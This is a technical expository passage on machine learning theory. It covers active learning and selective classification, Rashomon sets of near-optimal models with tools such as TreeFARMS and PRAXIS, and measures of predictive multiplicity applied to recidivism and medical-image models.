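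Dasgupta measures this difficulty with a splitting index, ρ. When two hypotheses are too far apart, the learner must eliminate at least one to be sure of the accuracy it wants. A good question eliminates at least one member of many such pairs, whatever the answer. Roughly, ρ is the share of pairs that the learner can count on breaking up with one question, even for the least favourable collection of pairs. Any active learner needs at least about 1/ρ labels for some targets, and Dasgupta describes one that needs about d/ρ, ignoring logarithmic factors. The index is 1/2 for thresholds and about ε for the slices on the circle.

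The same class also contains easy targets. If the negative part covers a third of the circle, a few random queries will find a point in it, and a binary search will then locate its ends. Finding the first negative point is the step that can take many queries. *The true sample complexity of active learning* argues for this reason that lower bounds of order 1/ε need careful interpretation. Once the learner has found a slice of a given size, improving accuracy further takes few labels. In the limit, active learning often needs exponentially fewer labels than passive learning, even on problems where researchers had thought it useless.

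A few unusual inputs can also make a hard problem easy. Dasgupta adds a third dimension and a second circle of inputs that makes up a tiny fraction τ of the data. Hypotheses that cut only a thin slice from the first circle cut the second exactly in half. The learner can therefore use binary search on the second circle to find where to look on the first, which reduces the number of labels from about 1/ε to about log(1/ε). But it has to go through at least about 1/τ unlabeled inputs to find those on the second circle.

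### Keeping hypotheses that are nearly the best

Like candidate elimination, all the methods above discard a hypothesis once it disagrees with a single label, so one false label can remove the best hypothesis. In the midpoint search, a false label at the first step permanently confines the learner to the wrong half of the line. Active learners are especially vulnerable to such errors because the most informative inputs tend to lie near the boundary between the classes, where labels are often least reliable.

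Balcan, Beygelzimer and Langford (2006), in *Agnostic Active Learning*, gave the first active learning algorithm that works with any kind of noise. "Agnostic" means that it doesn't assume a perfect hypothesis exists. The algorithm, A², gets labels for random inputs from the disagreement region and uses them to calculate a lower and an upper limit for each hypothesis's error rate there. It eliminates a hypothesis only if its lower limit is above the smallest upper limit of any hypothesis. If the smallest upper limit is 14%, a hypothesis with limits of 12% and 18% stays, because it might still be the best, while one with limits of 15% and 21% is eliminated. The remaining hypotheses all give the same answers outside the disagreement region, so they make the same mistakes there, and the learner only has to compare them inside it.

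The hypotheses that A² keeps form a Rashomon set in all but name. Suppose that each limit lies a distance G from the error rate measured on the sample, as in one standard version of the algorithm. A hypothesis with measured error L(f) then survives if L(f) − G is at most m + G, where m is the lowest measured error. This is the same as

L(f) ≤ m + 2G,

which defines a Rashomon set with an absolute tolerance of 2G. The tolerance here comes from statistical uncertainty and shrinks as labels accumulate, whereas an analyst who studies a Rashomon set usually picks a fixed one. For thresholds, a standard formula for G at 95% confidence gives a tolerance of about 23 percentage points after 1,000 labels and 8 points after 10,000. (These are worst-case figures, and the errors are those inside the disagreement region.)

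Noise also limits how many labels active learning can save. Let η be the error rate of the best hypothesis and ε the additional error allowed. For thresholds, Balcan and colleagues prove an exponential saving if η is less than ε/16. If η is larger than ε, their bound on the number of labels grows as η²/ε², and Kääriäinen shows that no active learner can improve on this rate in the worst case. When the best hypothesis is wrong 10% of the time, reducing ε tenfold can therefore require a hundred times as many labels. A² is still guaranteed never to need many more labels than ordinary learning from random examples.

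Keeping track of every near-best hypothesis is usually impractical. Dasgupta, Hsu and Monteleoni avoid this in *A general agnostic active learning algorithm* by training two models for each new input, one forced to label it positive and the other negative. If one model makes many more errors than the other on the data so far, the learner adopts the better model's label without requesting the true one. If the difference is small, near-best hypotheses disagree about the input, and the learner requests the true label. In a test on 10,000 random points with the interval from 0.4 to 0.6 as the target, the algorithm requested 2,141 labels.

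For small decision trees, the committee can now be the whole Rashomon set. *REALITrees* (Nguyen, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) lists every near-optimal tree after each new label, then requests a label for the input on which the trees' votes are most evenly divided. In the main version, trees with lower loss have more weight. Trees that compute the same function still vote separately, because the researchers regard many similar trees as evidence for that function.

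Across 20 real datasets, the method typically needed less than half as many labels as random sampling to achieve 70% of the possible gain in accuracy. It was up to 4.5 percentage points more accurate than a conventional committee, whose members differ because each is trained on a random part of the data. In a synthetic test, its performance levelled off nearly 100 labels earlier than that of conventional committees when 25% of the labels were flipped, but this advantage disappeared when 45% were flipped.

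The method did worst when the hypothesis class did not contain the true rule. Nguyen and colleagues generated labels with a linear rule that small trees can only approximate, and all the tree committees, including theirs, did worse than random sampling. Disagreement among the candidates is a good way to choose which examples to label only if some of the candidates are close to the truth.

### Answering only where the candidates agree

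A learner can also use the disagreement region to decide when not to answer. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) analyse this setting, called selective classification, in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*. The learner's coverage is the share of inputs it answers, and its risk is its error rate on those inputs. If it answers only where all the surviving hypotheses agree, its risk is zero, provided that the true rule is in the class and the labels are correct. Candidate elimination requires the same two conditions.

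This guarantee holds for any input, including inputs absent from training. Only the coverage depends on the distribution. In the example with red crosses and blue rings, a selective learner would answer correctly on the two training objects and abstain on the other six. An ordinary learner would pick one of the seven surviving hypotheses and answer on all eight.

How often the learner must decline depends on the hypothesis class. With thresholds, it declines only inside the interval where the threshold could still lie, which after 98 random labels covers 2% of inputs on average. If the hypotheses are intervals and every label so far has been negative, the learner has to decline on every new point, however many labels it has seen, because a tiny positive interval could still lie around that point.

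When labels are noisy, a learner cannot achieve zero risk. El-Yaniv and Wiener show in *Agnostic Selective Classification* that, under a technical condition on the noise, it can still match the best hypothesis in the class on the inputs it answers. The share of inputs it declines shrinks as the data grow, at a rate proportional to Hanneke's disagreement coefficient. But the best hypothesis can be wrong, and it is the best only on the distribution that supplied the data. The method also requires finding the hypothesis with the fewest errors on noisy data, which is computationally difficult for many classes.

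## Rashomon sets: proofs of size and complete lists of near-optimal models

Rashomon sets, unlike version spaces, remain useful when no model fits every example, as is common with real data. Researchers have proved theorems about their size and, for some kinds of model, listed every member.

### The Rashomon ratio

Semenova and colleagues measure the size of a Rashomon set by the Rashomon ratio, the share of the hypothesis class that lies in the set. If 1,000 models in a class of 100,000 are near-optimal, the ratio is 1%. For infinite classes, they use volumes instead of counts. Unlike the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, which depends only on the class, the Rashomon ratio also depends on the data.

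A Rashomon set can contain millions of models even when the Rashomon ratio is tiny. Suppose a model class can label 100 training examples in every possible way, and count two models as one if they label these examples identically. The best model makes no errors, so a tolerance of 5 percentage points admits every labeling with at most five errors. There are about 79 million of these, or roughly 6 in 10^23 of the 2^100 possible labelings.

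### Why a large set may contain a simple model

If many models are accurate, some of them may be simple enough for a person to read. Semenova and colleagues formalize this idea in theorems about two hypothesis classes, one inside the other. For example, the larger class could be all linear models and the smaller one scoring systems, which are linear models with a few whole-number coefficients.

Their basic theorem assumes that the larger class's Rashomon set, defined by loss over the whole training distribution, contains at least one simple model. The simple model that performs best on the training data then probably has a loss close to that of the best model in the larger class, so an analyst can search only the simple class and lose little accuracy. Nobody can check the assumption directly, because the training distribution is unknown.

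The assumption is more likely to hold when the Rashomon ratio is large. To show this, Semenova and colleagues first treat the simple class as a random sample from the larger one. If the larger class has 100,000 models and a ratio of 1%, a sample of 526 models is enough for the theorem's conclusion to hold with 99% probability. With a ratio of 0.1%, the sample must contain 5,156 models.

Real classes of simple models are not random samples, so a further theorem relies on two other conditions. Every near-optimal model must have a simple model that makes nearly the same predictions. The loss must also be smooth, so that models with nearly the same predictions have nearly the same loss. For example, any function with values between 0 and 1 can be approximated to within 0.05 by a function that takes only ten values. If the loss changes by no more than the prediction does, the approximation's loss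 is at most 0.05 higher. Any model whose loss is at least 0.05 below the cut-off therefore has such an approximation inside the Rashomon set. A more widely spread Rashomon set must contain a larger number of distinct simple models.

Either condition can fail. The simple models might all lie outside the Rashomon set. Smoothness fails for the plain error rate when a model turns a score into a yes-or-no answer, because a tiny change in the score can reverse the answer.

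Semenova and colleagues looked for signs of these effects in 38 public datasets. They estimated each ratio by sampling decision trees up to seven questions deep, with a tolerance of 5 percentage points, and trained five standard algorithms on the same data. Where the ratio was large, the five training accuracies were within about 5 points of each other, and accuracy was similar on new data. This suggests that when very different algorithms reach similar accuracy, which is easy to check, the Rashomon set is probably large and a search for a simple model is worth the effort.

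"Large" here means a ratio of about 10^−39 or 10^−40, compared with 10^−42 or less for the small ones. A random sample would need roughly 10^39 models to have a good chance of including a near-optimal one, so the random-sample theorem can't explain why simple models did well on these datasets. Simple models must be accurate, or lie close to accurate models, far more often than models picked at random. The rule of thumb is only a correlation. Algorithms might score alike because they have all found nearly the same function, and Semenova and colleagues warn that their trees may be a poor substitute for other model classes on data such as images.

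### How noise affects the set

Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) argue in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* that Rashomon ratios are often large for data about people because the labels are noisy. For instance, whether a released prisoner will be arrested again within two years depends partly on chance events that no variable records.

Some of the effect is simple arithmetic. If noise flips each label with probability ρ, a model with error rate e has an expected error rate of

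ρ + (1 − 2ρ)e.

With ρ = 20%, error rates of 10% and 14% become 26% and 28.4%, so the gap between the two models narrows from 4 points to 2.4. The worse model was outside a tolerance of 3 points before the flips and is within it afterward. Random flips can therefore add models to a Rashomon set with a fixed absolute tolerance but can't remove any, when error is measured over the whole distribution.

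The paper's main argument has four steps and depends on how analysts respond to noise. First, noise raises the variance of the loss. For the model with a 10% error rate, it rises from 0.09 to 0.19. Second, higher variance makes training results a worse guide to new data. With 1,000 examples and a million near-optimal models, the paper's bound on the gap between true and training error would grow from 6.6 points to 9.2 if the largest variance in the set rose by that much. Third, an analyst who notices poor results on held-out data switches to a simpler class of models. In the paper's experiments on four real datasets, adding noise made cross-validation (repeated testing on held-out parts of the data) favour shallower trees. Fourth, the simpler class has a larger Rashomon ratio, because reducing the depth removes bad trees much faster than good ones. The paper reports this last step on 19 datasets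 and proves it for decision trees under additional assumptions.

The fourth step concerns the ratio, which can rise while the number of near-optimal models falls. This step supports the claim that simple models do well on noisy data, but it doesn't show that noise leaves an analyst with more models to choose from. The arithmetic above is better evidence for that, as is a separate finding that predictions within the Rashomon set tend to differ more as label noise increases, even when the model class stays the same.

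### Does accuracy require complexity?

In the paper that named the Rashomon effect, Breiman instead saw a conflict between accuracy and simplicity, which he called the Occam dilemma. "Accuracy generally requires more complex prediction methods," he wrote. He gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability but a B for prediction.

Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, replies that Breiman's two ideas are incompatible. If many different models fit about equally well, some of them are probably simple, and the conflict between simplicity and accuracy disappears. Rudin thinks Breiman saw a conflict because the simple models of his day were poor. A linear model has to raise or lower a person's predicted risk by the same amount for every year of age, whereas the risk of reoffending falls with age and then levels off. Breiman's tree-building program, CART, chose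 one question at a time by rules of thumb and never searched for the best tree as a whole. Its B grade therefore reflected how CART built trees, and a more accurate tree of the same size might have existed. Modern programs can find such trees in seconds or minutes.

Starting in 2007, Rudin worked on predicting manhole fires and explosions in New York City, using repair tickets and cable records that went back to the 1880s. Boosting and other complex methods did no better than logistic regression, and engineers who could read the simpler model helped correct the data. Logistic regression also slightly outperformed boosted trees on the FICO credit data described earlier.

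Rudin limits the claim to tabular data with noisy outcomes. Image labels contain little randomness, since a photograph of a chair always shows a chair, and very complex neural networks dominate both vision and language. Even for tables, McTavish, Rudin and colleagues write in a 2026 paper that ensembles of many trees consistently rank near the top of benchmarks. Rudin would answer that the differences are usually too small to matter. The dispute is also partly about the word "simple". Rudin applies it to any model that fits on an index card or a sheet of paper, including curves and optimized trees that Breiman probably did not have in mind.

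Within those limits Rudin's argument is stronger, but the existence of many good models is not enough to prove it. D'Amour describes vision and language networks with great multiplicity but no known simple alternative. Semenova's theorems explain how this can happen, because they also require simple models to lie close to the accurate ones.

### TreeFARMS: listing every near-optimal tree

For small decision trees, a program can list every simple, accurate model, so nobody has to infer whether one exists. Xin and colleagues introduced TreeFARMS, the first program to do this on real datasets. There are too many trees to check one by one. With only 20 yes-or-no features, there are about 8.4 × 10^18 trees up to four questions deep, according to a figure cited in *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026).

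TreeFARMS scores each tree by its objective,

error rate + λ × number of leaves,

where λ is the penalty per leaf. With λ = 0.01, an extra leaf is worthwhile only if it reduces the error rate by more than 1 percentage point. The program first uses an existing solver to find the lowest possible objective. It then multiplies this by 1 + ε to get the cut-off. If the best tree has four leaves and a 30% error rate, its objective is 0.34, and a tolerance of 10% puts the cut-off at 0.374.

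The program then builds trees from the top down. It treats some leaves of a partial tree as final and others as open to further questions. The errors in the final leaves can't disappear, and further questions can only add leaves. If those errors and the penalty for the current leaves together exceed the cut-off, the program can discard the partial tree and every tree that could grow from it.

A second bound uses people who look identical in the data but have different outcomes. No tree can separate them, so every tree must make at least as many errors as there are people in the smaller outcome group. Suppose there are 1,000 people, λ is 0.01 and the cut-off is 0.30. A partial tree with four leaves and 200 errors in its final leaves has an objective of at least 0.20 + 0.04 = 0.24, so the first bound does not rule it out. But if its open leaves contain 70 unavoidable errors, the minimum rises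 to 0.31 and the program discards the tree. The program also checks whether adding another question would exceed the cut-off. If the minimum is 0.295, any further question would add at least 0.01, so the program stops extending that tree.

A program that searches for only the best tree can discard anything worse than the best one found so far. TreeFARMS has to keep the cut-off fixed, and it switches off two of the original solver's shortcuts that could discard near-optimal trees. Its remaining bounds cannot discard a tree that belongs in the Rashomon set, so the final list is complete.

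The list may still be too long to store tree by tree. TreeFARMS therefore groups subtrees that handle the same examples and have the same objective, and stores each group once. In a toy case from the paper, the first question splits ten examples into two halves. The left half has five possible subtrees, with objectives of 0.30, 0.20 or 0.10, and the right half has three, with objectives of 0.20 or 0.10. They form 15 complete trees, but the program only has to add six pairs of objectives. With a cut-off of 0.40, only the pair 0.30 + 0.20 fails, which removes one tree and leaves 14. The savings grow quickly, because the objective can take only about as many values as there are training examples, while the trees may number in the millions. The program also keeps a count for each group, so it can draw random trees from a set too large to write out.

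| Dataset | Examples | Yes-or-no features | Near-optimal trees | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional voting | 435 | 32 | 1 | 17 seconds |
| FICO credit risk | 10,459 | 17 | about 81,000 | 64 minutes |
| COMPAS rearrests | 6,907 | 12 | about 265,000 | 3 seconds |
| Monk2 (artificial) | 169 | 11 | about 106 million | 46 seconds |
| Expensive-restaurant coupons | 1,417 | 15 | about 440 million | 5 minutes |

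These runs used λ = 0.01 and a tolerance of 10%, except on the voting data, where a tolerance of 15% still allowed only one tree. The running time depends more on how hard it is to rule trees out than on how many remain. The FICO data took about 12 times as long as the restaurant data but produced a tiny fraction as many trees.

Xin and colleagues also gave four sampling methods about the same amount of time. On COMPAS, a random forest found the most near-optimal trees, roughly 200 of the 265,000. On Monk2, a Bayesian method found 488 distinct trees in total, whether near-optimal or not. An empirical Rashomon set can therefore be a very small part of the full one.

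### PRAXIS: a faster, nearly complete list

TreeFARMS becomes impractical with many features or deeper trees. To run faster, Heile and colleagues' program, PRAXIS, gives up the guarantee of a complete list. For each possible question, a fast heuristic completes the tree on both sides. If the two completed sides together exceed the cut-off, PRAXIS discards the question. Otherwise it explores each side in the same way, limiting the left side to what remains of the cut-off after subtracting the heuristic's solution for the right side. If it later finds a better solution on one side, it raises the limit for the other and searches again.

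TreeFARMS discards a partial tree only if its best conceivable completion would be too poor, whereas PRAXIS discards one if the completion its heuristic found is too poor. Suppose the cut-off is 100 errors, counting each leaf penalty as an equivalent number of errors. If the heuristic finds subtrees with 60 and 45 errors for the two branches of a question, PRAXIS discards the question because the total is 105, even though the best subtrees might have had 55 and 43, for a total of 98. PRAXIS can therefore miss trees that belong in the set, but it can check that every tree it returns does belong.

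In practice it misses few trees. Heile and colleagues compared its output with the exact set on 22 datasets, using a tolerance of 3%. With λ = 0.02, it found every tree on 20 datasets and an average of at least 99.4% of the trees on each of the other two. With λ = 0.005, its lowest average on any dataset was 98.4%.

| Dataset | Examples | Features | PRAXIS | SORTeD | TreeFARMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
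| COMPAS | 4,966 | 44 | 0.09 seconds, 130 MB | 7 seconds, 164 MB | 65 seconds, 3.7 GB |
| Diabetes | 253,680 | 33 | 0.8 seconds, 292 MB | 11 minutes, 1.1 GB | 9 minutes, 28 GB |
| Churn | 5,000 | 472 | 35 seconds, 279 MB | 34 hours, 22 GB | did not finish |
| Higgs | 11,000,000 | 84 | 40 minutes, 22 GB | did not finish | did not finish |

SORTeD is a newer exact program. The limits were 90 hours and 200 GB of memory. In the worst case, the exact programs need exponential time for each tree they output, while PRAXIS needs only polynomial time. Researchers can measure PRAXIS's recall only on problems that an exact program can finish, so its recall is least certain on the problems that exact programs can't finish, where it is most useful. Missing 1% of the trees hardly affects an average over the set, but it could matter to someone who wants to know whether any near-optimal tree treats a particular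 person differently.

### Other kinds of model

An infinite Rashomon set can sometimes be described by a formula. In ridge regression, which adds a penalty for large coefficients to ordinary linear regression, Semenova and colleagues show that the near-optimal coefficients fill an ellipsoid centred on the best ones. Unusually, the ellipsoid's size doesn't depend on the quantity the model predicts. Generalized additive models, which add up a separate curve for each variable, generally have no such exact formula, but Heile and colleagues note that sampling around the best model's weights can approximate their Rashomon sets efficiently.

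Rule lists, which apply if-then rules in order, are a special case of decision trees. A modified version of PRAXIS is guaranteed to find all the near-optimal rule lists for a given depth and set of features. Earlier programs for rule lists and rule sets kept only one model for each collection of conditions, so Xin and colleagues count the output of these programs as a small part of the Rashomon set. When a class combines several kinds of model, researchers usually estimate the size of its Rashomon set. Semenova and colleagues treated the models of their five algorithms as one large class, but could measure its Rashomon ratio only indirectly, through the sampled trees.

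### How much the good models rely on a variable

With a complete list of the good models, an analyst can measure how important a variable is to all of them. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici proposed a measure for this, model class reliance, in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*. To calculate a single model's reliance on a variable, the analyst pairs up the examples, swaps the variable's values within each pair, and divides the model's new loss by its old loss. A result of 1 means the swap did not change the loss. Model class reliance is the range from the lowest to the highest result across the Rashomon set.

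Xin and colleagues use the same idea for trees, but include the leaf penalty in both losses. The four-leaf tree, for example, has a 30% error rate and an objective of 0.34. If swapping the number of prior offences raises its error rate to 40%, its objective rises to 0.44, and its reliance on that variable is 0.44/0.34, or 1.29. If the minimum reliance across the set is high, every good tree relies heavily on the variable, and if the maximum is near 1, no good tree relies on it much.

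For the COMPAS data, Xin and colleagues found that several features based on prior offences had high maximums, so some near-optimal trees relied on them heavily. Other good trees may not need those features, since they may get similar information from different ones. By contrast, in data on who would accept a coupon for a bar, two features that record how often a person goes to bars had both the highest minimums and the highest maximums, so they mattered most whichever good tree an analyst chose.

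Calculating the lowest and highest reliance on a variable was previously practical only for some simpler model classes, because the extremes are hard to find when variables interact. With a complete list, the program calculates every tree's reliance and takes the minimum and maximum. A random quarter of the trees usually gave nearly the same range as the full list. These figures describe what the models use to make predictions, and Xin and colleagues warn against interpreting the trees as causal.

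### Why the counts vary so much

Published counts for COMPAS range from hundreds to a trillion:

| Penalty per leaf (λ) | Tolerance | What counts as one model | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 15% of the best objective | each tree | about 10^12 |
| 0.01 | 10% of the best objective | each tree | about 265,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 above the best, at most three questions deep | each tree | 12,785 |
| 0.01 | same | each tree without pointless final questions | 3,913 |
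| 0.01 | same | each logically distinct tree | 2,135 |
| 0.01 | same | each distinct function, allowing for links between questions about one variable | 641 |

A final question is pointless if both answers lead to the same prediction. Most of the first reduction comes from removing trees with such questions, and the rest comes from merging equivalent trees, as described earlier. For the FICO data, the same steps reduce 8,086 trees to 752.

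Duplicates don't affect the lowest and highest reliance across the set, but they distort averages, because a function that many trees can express is counted once for each tree. McTavish and colleagues tested this in their 2025 paper, using artificial data with known importance for three variables and a method based on how importance is distributed across the near-optimal trees. Merging equivalent trees reduced the distance between the estimate and the truth by more than a fifth for each variable. On COMPAS, merging shifted importance away from age and juvenile crimes and towards the number of prior offences.

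Duplicates are difficult to recognize. The 2025 method reduces each tree to a minimal logical formula and compares the formulas. *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees* (Marques-Silva and Ignatiev, 2025) shows that this method can take exponential time and can give wrong answers unless two conditions hold, one of which may be hard to guarantee.

McTavish and colleagues' 2026 method avoids the formulas. It keeps a list of test inputs on which each distinct tree found so far gives a different pattern of answers. If a new tree's pattern is new, the tree is a new function. If the pattern matches a stored tree's, the program compares the two trees directly. If they are equivalent, it drops the new one. Otherwise, it finds an input on which they differ and adds that input to the list. Each new tree requires at most one direct comparison, and the finished list is enough to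 distinguish all the functions in the set.

### What a complete list can settle

With a complete list, an analyst can answer yes-or-no questions about the whole class with certainty. If every tree on the list uses a certain variable, so does every near-optimal tree in the class. Some conclusions also hold when a few examples are removed from the data. Xin and colleagues prove that if the tolerance is large enough, the list for the full data contains the best tree for any such reduced dataset. If the best objective is 0.34, a tolerance of 6% is enough to allow for removing any 1% of the examples.

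This certainty applies only to the class the analyst defined. For COMPAS, Xin and colleagues let trees split on age only at 21, 23, 26 and 46, so their list contains no tree that splits at 30, however accurate it might be. Heile and colleagues used a version of COMPAS with 44 features, while Xin and colleagues used one with 12, and a complete list for one version is not complete for the other.

The list is also based on loss on the training examples. Semenova and colleagues prove that a model chosen before seeing those examples is unlikely to do much worse over the whole distribution than in training. With 6,907 examples, the chance that its true error rate exceeds its training error rate by more than 2 percentage points is at most 0.4%. That guarantee does not cover every tree on a long list at once, because some may be on it only because they happened to fit the training examples well.

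Complete lists exist only for model classes that are discrete and small enough to search. Exact formulas exist mainly for convex problems such as ridge regression, where the loss has a single valley. Even for trees, when Heile and colleagues raised the depth limit to seven, the exact program SORTeD failed to finish within 150 hours on some datasets, while PRAXIS took 11 seconds. Neural networks have too many parameter settings to list and a loss with many separate valleys, so researchers have to rely on samples of trained networks or estimates of volume.

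## Predictive multiplicity: equally accurate models measured on the same people

An analyst can count how many people the choice between near-optimal models affects without listing all the models. For some model classes, a program can search for near-optimal models that disagree with the one an organization plans to use. Marx and colleagues applied this approach to predictions of rearrest and introduced two measures of disagreement.

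### Ambiguity and discrepancy

Both measures start from a baseline model h₀, usually the one with the lowest error rate on the n people in the training data. Let R be the Rashomon set, with an absolute tolerance of ε above the baseline's error rate. Ambiguity is the share of people for whom at least one model in R contradicts the baseline:

ambiguity = (1/n) × Σᵢ max_{h in R} 1[h(xᵢ) ≠ h₀(xᵢ)].

The term 1[…] equals 1 if the two predictions for person i differ and 0 if they match. Discrepancy is the largest share of predictions that could change if the organization replaced the baseline with a single other model from R:

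discrepancy = max_{h in R} (1/n) × Σᵢ 1[h(xᵢ) ≠ h₀(xᵢ)].

Ambiguity and discrepancy differ only in the order of the sum and the maximum. Discrepancy is never larger than ambiguity, because it has to use the same model for everybody, while ambiguity can use a different model for each person.

Suppose three classifiers each make yes-or-no predictions about ten people. Classifier A, the baseline, is wrong about persons 1 and 2, B is wrong about 3 and 4, and C is wrong about 5 and 6, so all three have an error rate of 20%. Replacing A with B changes the predictions for persons 1 to 4, and replacing A with C changes those for 1, 2, 5 and 6. Either replacement changes four of the ten predictions, so discrepancy is 40%. Persons 1 to 6 each get a prediction from B or C that differs from A's, so ambiguity is 60%.

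When two models answer a yes-or-no question differently, exactly one of them is wrong. If their error rates are e₁ and e₂, and both are wrong about a share s of the people, they disagree about a share

e₁ + e₂ − 2s.

The share of people on whom two models disagree is therefore at most the sum of their error rates. A model in R has an error rate of at most the baseline's plus ε, so discrepancy is at most ε plus twice the baseline's error rate. A and B reach the limit of 40% because they share no errors. Ambiguity can be higher because the errors of many models can contribute to it. The four linear classifiers described earlier, each wrong about a different quarter of 100 points, have a discrepancy of 50% and an ambiguity of 100%.

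When both error rates are zero, so is the limit on disagreement. The members of a version space make no errors on the training examples, so they can differ only on other inputs.

### Predicting rearrest in the United States

Marx and colleagues built eight datasets from three sources: the COMPAS data, a study of felony defendants in large cities, and a study of prisoners released in 1994. The datasets range from 5,380 to 114,522 people, with about 20 features each. The models predicted rearrest or, in one dataset, failure to appear in court. After the researchers balanced the data so that half the cases had each outcome, the best linear classifiers they found had training error rates of 31% to 38%.

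The researchers measured disagreement with integer programming, which can search a whole class of models and prove that its answer is the best possible. For discrepancy, the program searches for the linear classifier that disagrees with the baseline on the most people while staying within the tolerance. For ambiguity, it takes one person at a time and finds the most accurate linear classifier whose prediction for that person differs from the baseline's. If this classifier is within the tolerance, the person's prediction counts as ambiguous. When the program runs out of time, it reports a lower and an upper bound.

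With a tolerance of 1 percentage point, ambiguity ranged from 4% to 53% across the eight datasets. For rearrests in the COMPAS data, ambiguity was 44% and discrepancy was 17%. The model that changed the most predictions had a training error rate of 33.6%, compared with 32.7% for the baseline. The formula above implies that both models misclassified the same 25% of people. They therefore shared about three quarters of their errors, which kept discrepancy far below its theoretical limit of 66%.

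Ambiguity was also higher for African Americans (72.9%) than for white people (37.2%) when the task was to predict rearrest for a violent crime.

Marx and colleagues then tried a simpler search that any analyst could run. They trained 1,100 logistic regressions on the COMPAS data with different penalties on the coefficients, and compared the good ones. They found an ambiguity of only 10% and a discrepancy of 7%. An incomplete search like this one gives only lower bounds on both measures.

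Even an exact figure for ambiguity depends heavily on the model class. Some classes are flexible enough to change one person's prediction without changing anyone else's. That adds at most one error, or 0.02 percentage points in a training set of about 4,300 people, so such a class would have an ambiguity of 100% at almost any tolerance. The COMPAS figure of 44% is the share of people whose predictions can be reversed by a *linear* classifier that is at most slightly less accurate.

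### Disagreement between risk scores

Many models give a probability instead of a yes or no, and the two measures can then miss large differences. In *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification*, Watson-Daniels, Parkes and Ustun (2022) give an example where one model puts a person's risk at 9.3% and an almost equally good model puts it at 40%, but both predict "no" at a 50% cut-off. The researchers therefore count two scores as conflicting if they differ by more than a chosen amount, such as 20 percentage points. They also report each person's viable prediction range, from the lowest to the highest score that any near-optimal model gives.

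The opposite problem arises when scores of 49% and 51% fall on either side of the cut-off. Hsu and Calmon (2022), in *Rashomon Capacity*, propose a measure that doesn't need a cut-off. For one person, it looks for a compromise score q that is as close as possible to the scores of all the near-optimal models. It measures the distance from a model's score p to q by the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

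D(p‖q) = Σₖ pₖ log₂(pₖ/qₖ),

where k runs over the possible outcomes. Let C be the average distance to the best compromise, with the models weighted in whatever way makes this average largest. The Rashomon capacity is 2^C. It equals 1 if all the models give the same score. With two possible outcomes, its maximum is 2, which requires one model to be certain of "yes" and another to be certain of "no".

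If two models put the same person's risk at 85% and 10%, the best compromise is about 47%, which is 0.46 bits from each, so the capacity is 2^0.46, or 1.37. For scores of 49% and 51%, the capacity is only 1.0002, although turning those scores into yes-or-no answers would raise it to 2. Hsu and Calmon acknowledge that the scale can make large differences look small. In the first example, a gap of 75 percentage points moves the capacity only about a third of the way from 1 to 2.

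For each person, a few models, at most one per possible outcome, are enough to calculate the capacity of the whole Rashomon set, but those models are hard to find. Hsu and Calmon start from a trained neural network and adjust its weights to push one person's score as far as possible in one direction, stopping when the loss exceeds the tolerance. This method found more disagreement than training 100 networks from different random starts, but both methods underestimate the capacity.

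### Medical images

Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, trained 1,500 neural networks on five kinds of medical image: abdominal CT scans, blood cells, breast ultrasounds, retinal scans and chest X-rays. The main experiments used four network designs, with 50 networks for each combination of design and image type. Within each group of 50, the networks differed only in the random starting weights of their last layer.

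The share of images on which the 50 networks did not all agree ranged from 1.2%, for one design on blood cells, to 50%, for another on breast ultrasounds. A patient's diagnosis could therefore depend on a random number unrelated to the patient.

How serious this is depends on whether the networks were equally good. Lockfisch and colleagues counted two networks as equivalent if the confidence intervals around their error rates overlapped, and only two of the 1,000 networks in the main experiments failed this test. But the test is lenient when there are few images. The breast ultrasound test set has only 156, so for one design, a network with a 21% error rate counted as equivalent to one with 9.6%. The researchers also ran McNemar's test, which compares two networks image by image and can detect smaller differences. Under that test, only 12% of the other networks for one design on CT scans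 were indistinguishable from the best one on the test set. So some of the disagreement is probably between better and worse networks.

The remaining 500 networks were used to test whether larger models disagree more. Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022), in *Model Multiplicity*, had argued that they might, even if they are more accurate, because a complicated model can separate "yes" cases from "no" cases in more ways. In the medical data, a network with almost four times as many parameters raised accuracy by 4.4 percentage points on both retinal scans and breast ultrasounds. The share of images on which all 50 networks agreed rose by 10 and 13 points, respectively. Where accuracy hardly changed, agreement hardly changed either. This fits the error-sum bound, since fewer errors lower the maximum possible disagreement, though that doesn't guarantee that actual disagreement will fall.

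### Released prisoners in Catalonia

The most recent of these measurements found less disagreement. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, studied RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to assess inmates' risk of reoffending. With help from the region's justice department, they identified which of 17,542 releases were followed by a new prison sentence for a crime committed within five years. They trained their models on 10,135 releases from 2010 to 2018 and tested them on the 1,881 people released in 2019.

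The models were simple scoring systems that add up whole-number points. The search kept those whose training error was within 1 percentage point of the starting model's and whose error rates were similar for different groups, such as Spanish nationals and foreigners. It found 78 models, which gave quite different weights to the same features. Yet pairs of models agreed on an average of 91% of the people in the test set, and all 78 agreed on nearly 70%.

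Singh and Castillo also calculated how much the models could have disagreed. If r of K models are wrong about a person, r × (K − r) pairs of models disagree about that person. For a given average error rate, total disagreement is greatest when the errors are spread as evenly as possible across people. If 78 models each misclassified 35% of people, which is about the error rate of this kind of model on the test set, average agreement could be as low as 54%. Actual agreement was much higher because the models tended to be wrong about the same people. They disagreed mostly about people whose scores were close to the cut-off.

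These results are closer to the COMPAS results than they look. The 91% is an average over pairs of models, while ambiguity counts everyone whose prediction any near-optimal model would change. The closest equivalent in the Catalan study is the 30% of people on whom the 78 models did not all agree. That figure is again a lower bound. Singh and Castillo note that finding out whether some acceptable model reverses a person's prediction would require a separate search for each person. Their fairness conditions, and a rule that progress in prison could never raise a person's score, may also have excluded models that would have disagreed more.

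RisCanvi only advises prison staff, so a different prediction may not lead to a different decision. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) notes that research on predictive multiplicity generally doesn't test whether it does. Its field experiment in selective college admissions randomizes which of two equally accurate models' scores a reviewer sees.

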